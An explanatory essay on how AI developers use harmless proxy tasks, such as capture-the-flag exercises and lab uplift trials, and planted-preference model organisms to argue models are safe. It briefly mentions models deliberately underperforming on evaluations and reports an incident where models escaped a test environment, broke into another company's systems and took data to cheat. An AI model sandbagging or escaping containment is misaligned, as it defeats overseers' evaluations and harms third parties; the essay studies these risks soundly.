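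A better comparison would use pairs of traits that differ mainly in how harmful they are. A preference for Italian food and a preference for Russia's interests would be a good pair, since each favors one country and appears in one kind of discussion. Researchers could plant each preference in copies of the same model, using several training methods, and match how often the preferences appear. They would also need to include control models, check whether training had damaged the models, and test several more pairs.

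The harmful preference could be easier to detect than the harmless one, perhaps because it conflicts with the model's safety training and so requires larger changes. A method that finds the harmless preference would then probably find the harmful one too. If the harmful preference were harder to detect, success in detecting a preference for Italian food would make developers too confident in their methods.

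## How capability evaluations justify harmless tasks

Developers also rely on harmless tasks when they decide whether a model is safe to release. They want to know whether it could help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus. They can't let people try, so they test the model, or people using it, on safer tasks that need similar skills. If the results are poor, they infer that the dangerous task would be too hard as well.

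### The steps of an inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spell out this reasoning for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. This one is an inability argument, meaning that it tries to show that the model could not give dangerous help even with no safeguards in place. It has five steps:

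1. The developer describes a risk model: who might do harm, how, and to what. In the example, someone without technical expertise uses the AI to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers should cover at least the easiest routes to harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
2. The developer chooses proxy tasks. Here they are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player looks for a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them.
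3. The developer sets a threshold by estimating how people at different skill levels would score without AI. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. Evaluators run the tests, either with the model working as an agent or with people using it.
5. If the scores stay below the threshold, the developer concludes that this risk is of no concern.

The last step depends on a separate claim that the tasks and the threshold are adequate. Goemans and colleagues define adequacy strictly, requiring that failure to pass the threshold imply that the risk model is of no concern. They suggest supporting the claim with expert judgment or experiments.

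They also list ways the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. Scoring skills separately might miss what the model can do when it combines them. Evaluators might not bring out the model's full ability, either because they use poor prompts or too few tools, or because the model deliberately underperforms.

### Why the proxy must not be too hard

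Failure on the proxy rules out the dangerous ability only if every model with that ability would pass the proxy, so the proxy must be no harder than the real task. Goemans and colleagues describe proxy tasks as ones where performance correlates with the dangerous ability, but correlation isn't enough, because the two could rise and fall together even if the proxy always demands more skill.

Suppose the exercises use modern, well-maintained software, while a small water company runs an old system with many known flaws. A model could fail every exercise and still help someone attack the water company. The developer would then underestimate the risk, even though the exercise results were sound.

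| | The model fails the proxy | The model passes the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy easier than the real task | The real task is probably out of reach | The real task may still be out of reach |
| Proxy harder than the real task | The real task may still be within reach | The real task is probably within reach |

In an inability argument, researchers generalize from a model's failure. They use worst-case model organisms to generalize from a method's success, so these organisms have to meet the opposite condition.

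In practice, developers can't be certain that every dangerous model would pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help with the real attack. If 30% of dangerous models would fail the proxy, along with 90% of safe ones, then after a failure the chance is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%

That is lower than 20% but far from zero. The template treats each claim as either true or false, though Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities to claims.

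A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence makes a related complaint about tests of whether AI could help a layperson make a bioweapon. A model that fails them is probably safe, but passing doesn't clearly show that a model is dangerous, so companies respond to a pass by making a harder test. The complaint applies to proxies that are easier than the real task. If companies keep raising the difficulty, a test may eventually become harder than that task, and failing it will no longer suggest that a model is safe.

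For the strongest models, the cyber version of the argument is already hard to make. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat. The break-in was better evidence of dangerous ability than any score on the exercises could have been. It also shows that a proxy task designed to be harmless can still lead to real damage.

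### Predicting results on a task nobody can run

Researchers could measure how well results on one task predict results on others, instead of arguing case by case that a proxy is adequate. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). They focus on uplift, which they define as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If people score 20% alone and 50% with AI, the uplift is 2.5.

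In their example, experts would rate each task on 18 features, including its complexity, the knowledge it requires, the tools it needs, and how easily its effects can be reversed. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are two tasks' ratings on feature *k*, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that feature, the similarity of the tasks is

*S* = Σ*w*ₖ*a*ₖ*b*ₖ / (Σ*w*ₖ*a*ₖ × Σ*w*ₖ*b*ₖ)

Before using a proxy to draw conclusions about a distant task, researchers would have to show that it predicts results on nearby tasks, for example with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. Out-of-sample R² measures how much predictions reduce squared error compared with always guessing the average, on results researchers did not use to make them. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as accurate as guessing the average.

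This bar is low for a decision about releasing a model. An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error by only about 13%. If uplift on different tasks typically differs from the average by 1.0, the predictions will still typically be wrong by about 0.87 (√0.75). The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and on the target, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by about 3%. Either standard might be enough to choose which proxies deserve more study.

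A high correlation between proxies and their targets would not show that the proxies are safe to rely on. If three proxies gave uplifts of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and their targets gave 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, the correlation would be perfect, but each proxy would understate the uplift on its target by half.

The similarity score *S* also has no fixed meaning unless researchers agree on what the weights add up to, because doubling every weight halves the score. In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare designing a way to make a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. They give the pair a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But they assumed the numbers that turn similarity into a probability, and those numbers would give even two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance. They present all of this as an illustration that needs testing.

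A better formula wouldn't solve the hardest problem, which is that the proposed protocol validates a proxy by also measuring uplift on the target task. Researchers need a proxy because they can't measure that safely. They can instead validate the proxy on pairs of safe tasks and then extrapolate. In the worked example, though, the two tasks differ by at most 0.2 on every feature except the four that describe risk, where they differ by 0.4 to 0.6. Safe tasks will nearly always have low ratings for potential harm, so they can't show whether predictions still hold when the potential for harm is high.

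Researchers can check part of the extrapolation. They can hold back the safe tasks that least resemble the proxy and see how quickly predictions get worse as the resemblance decreases. They can sometimes test a more sensitive version in private, as WMDP did with unpublished questions. In cybersecurity, they can run realistic attacks on copies of real systems, if the copies stay isolated. None of these checks directly tests a prediction about making a weapon.

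### Novices in the laboratory

Most studies of uplift in biology have tested what people can write, such as answers to questions or plans for an experiment. Two recent trials used harmless materials to test whether AI helps novices do the physical work.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task of about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

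On the first attempt, three people succeeded with AI and one without it. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper lists three for the other group, but the paper's counts for that group's two attempts add up to two. With so few people, neither total is strong evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference, a result at least as favorable to AI would occur half the time for four to three and about a quarter of the time for four to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck.

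Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy because people without AI could mostly complete it. They recommend safe, objectively scored tasks that represent a realistic threat, are divided into separate parts, and are too hard for all but a few people to complete without AI. If most of the control group succeeds, AI has little room to improve the result.

This last requirement conflicts with the safety case. A trial needs a task hard enough that most people fail it without AI, while an inability argument needs one no harder than the dangerous task it stands in for. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making tasks harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabeling samples. These obstacles would make uplift easier to detect, but they could also cause people to fail who would have succeeded under real conditions.

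Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, to use the internet either alone or with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the scorers did not know which group each sample came from.

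The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

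The trial provides decent evidence against a very large effect on these tasks, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people finished that they estimate only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside forecasters also expected too much. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the survey covered 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The safety case template accepts expert judgment as evidence that a proxy is adequate, but if experts misjudge how people will do on a harmless task whose design they know, their estimates of how that task relates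 to a dangerous one are probably less reliable.

### Was the harmless work easier or harder?

The trial was easier than making a real weapon because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Planned Obsolescence had proposed a more demanding trial, in which non-experts would get $50,000 and about three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, including finding the method and buying the equipment.

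In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. A real attacker might have more time, more motivation and more practice with AI than the participants, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. An attacker might not need to complete the whole workflow, either. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, failure to complete the trial's workflow doesn't rule out the easiest risk model, which Goemans and colleagues say developers must cover.

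Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them keep improving. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the trial's records, supports that warning. It examined the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. But many had also requested extra pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt.

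On that count, up to 41% of the people who correctly started the hands-on work succeeded, compared with 21% in the original analysis. The models had often given bad advice about the choice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial may therefore have measured a temporary weakness of the models more than a lasting barrier.

Written tests gave very different results from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus. These results aren't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's because the people, tasks and models differed. Still, a large uplift on written biology tasks evidently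 doesn't guarantee a large uplift in the laboratory, even when both tasks are safe enough to test. It is therefore risky to use either one to estimate the size of the uplift on a dangerous task.

### How developers and governments describe their proxies

In their safety policies, developers commit to measuring more than these tests can. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and a similar commitment from Anthropic. They found that companies test this with different tasks and scoring, often without reporting how many people took part. In the studies that reported uplift, it ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Participants in many of these studies wrote plans for an attack, so the subject was dangerous, but the written plan was still a stand-in for physical work.

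OpenAI describes some tasks as proxies in its recent documents. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model had to modify the DNA of "three benign proxy organisms" in a simulated laboratory. In another test, the model has to invent methods for prediction problems in biology. OpenAI says it believes that good and original solutions are "a useful proxy" for the kind of scientific creativity that could lead to unanticipated threats. This argument from similarity is plausible, but Goemans and colleagues ask for experiments or expert evidence that the tasks predict the real ability.

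Some proxies involve real laboratory work. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to see whether GPT-5 could make a routine laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. Unlike a written exam, this tests whether a model can learn from physical results, though not whether a novice could carry out the work.

Some developers withhold details of AI tools for biology to prevent misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK institute now called the AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate published tools from limited information. The results are meant to indicate whether agents could rebuild restricted tools, which takes nearly the same skill. However, models may have seen a published tool's code or documentation in training, which would make it easier to rebuild than a restricted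 one. Success could then exaggerate the threat, though failure would still be reassuring.

CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of safe tests, which can't fully reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises. It also recommends comparing what particular kinds of people can do with and without a model, an approach it likens to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Evaluators could make these disclosures more useful by listing how each proxy is easier or harder than the real task.

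They would also need to update their evidence often. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running, according to a post by its co-author Luca Righetti for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers use for each release. If a trial finds more uplift than the cheaper tests predicted, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts. It can't do that for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so the evidence for a harmless proxy needs to be stronger before a developer releases a model's weights.
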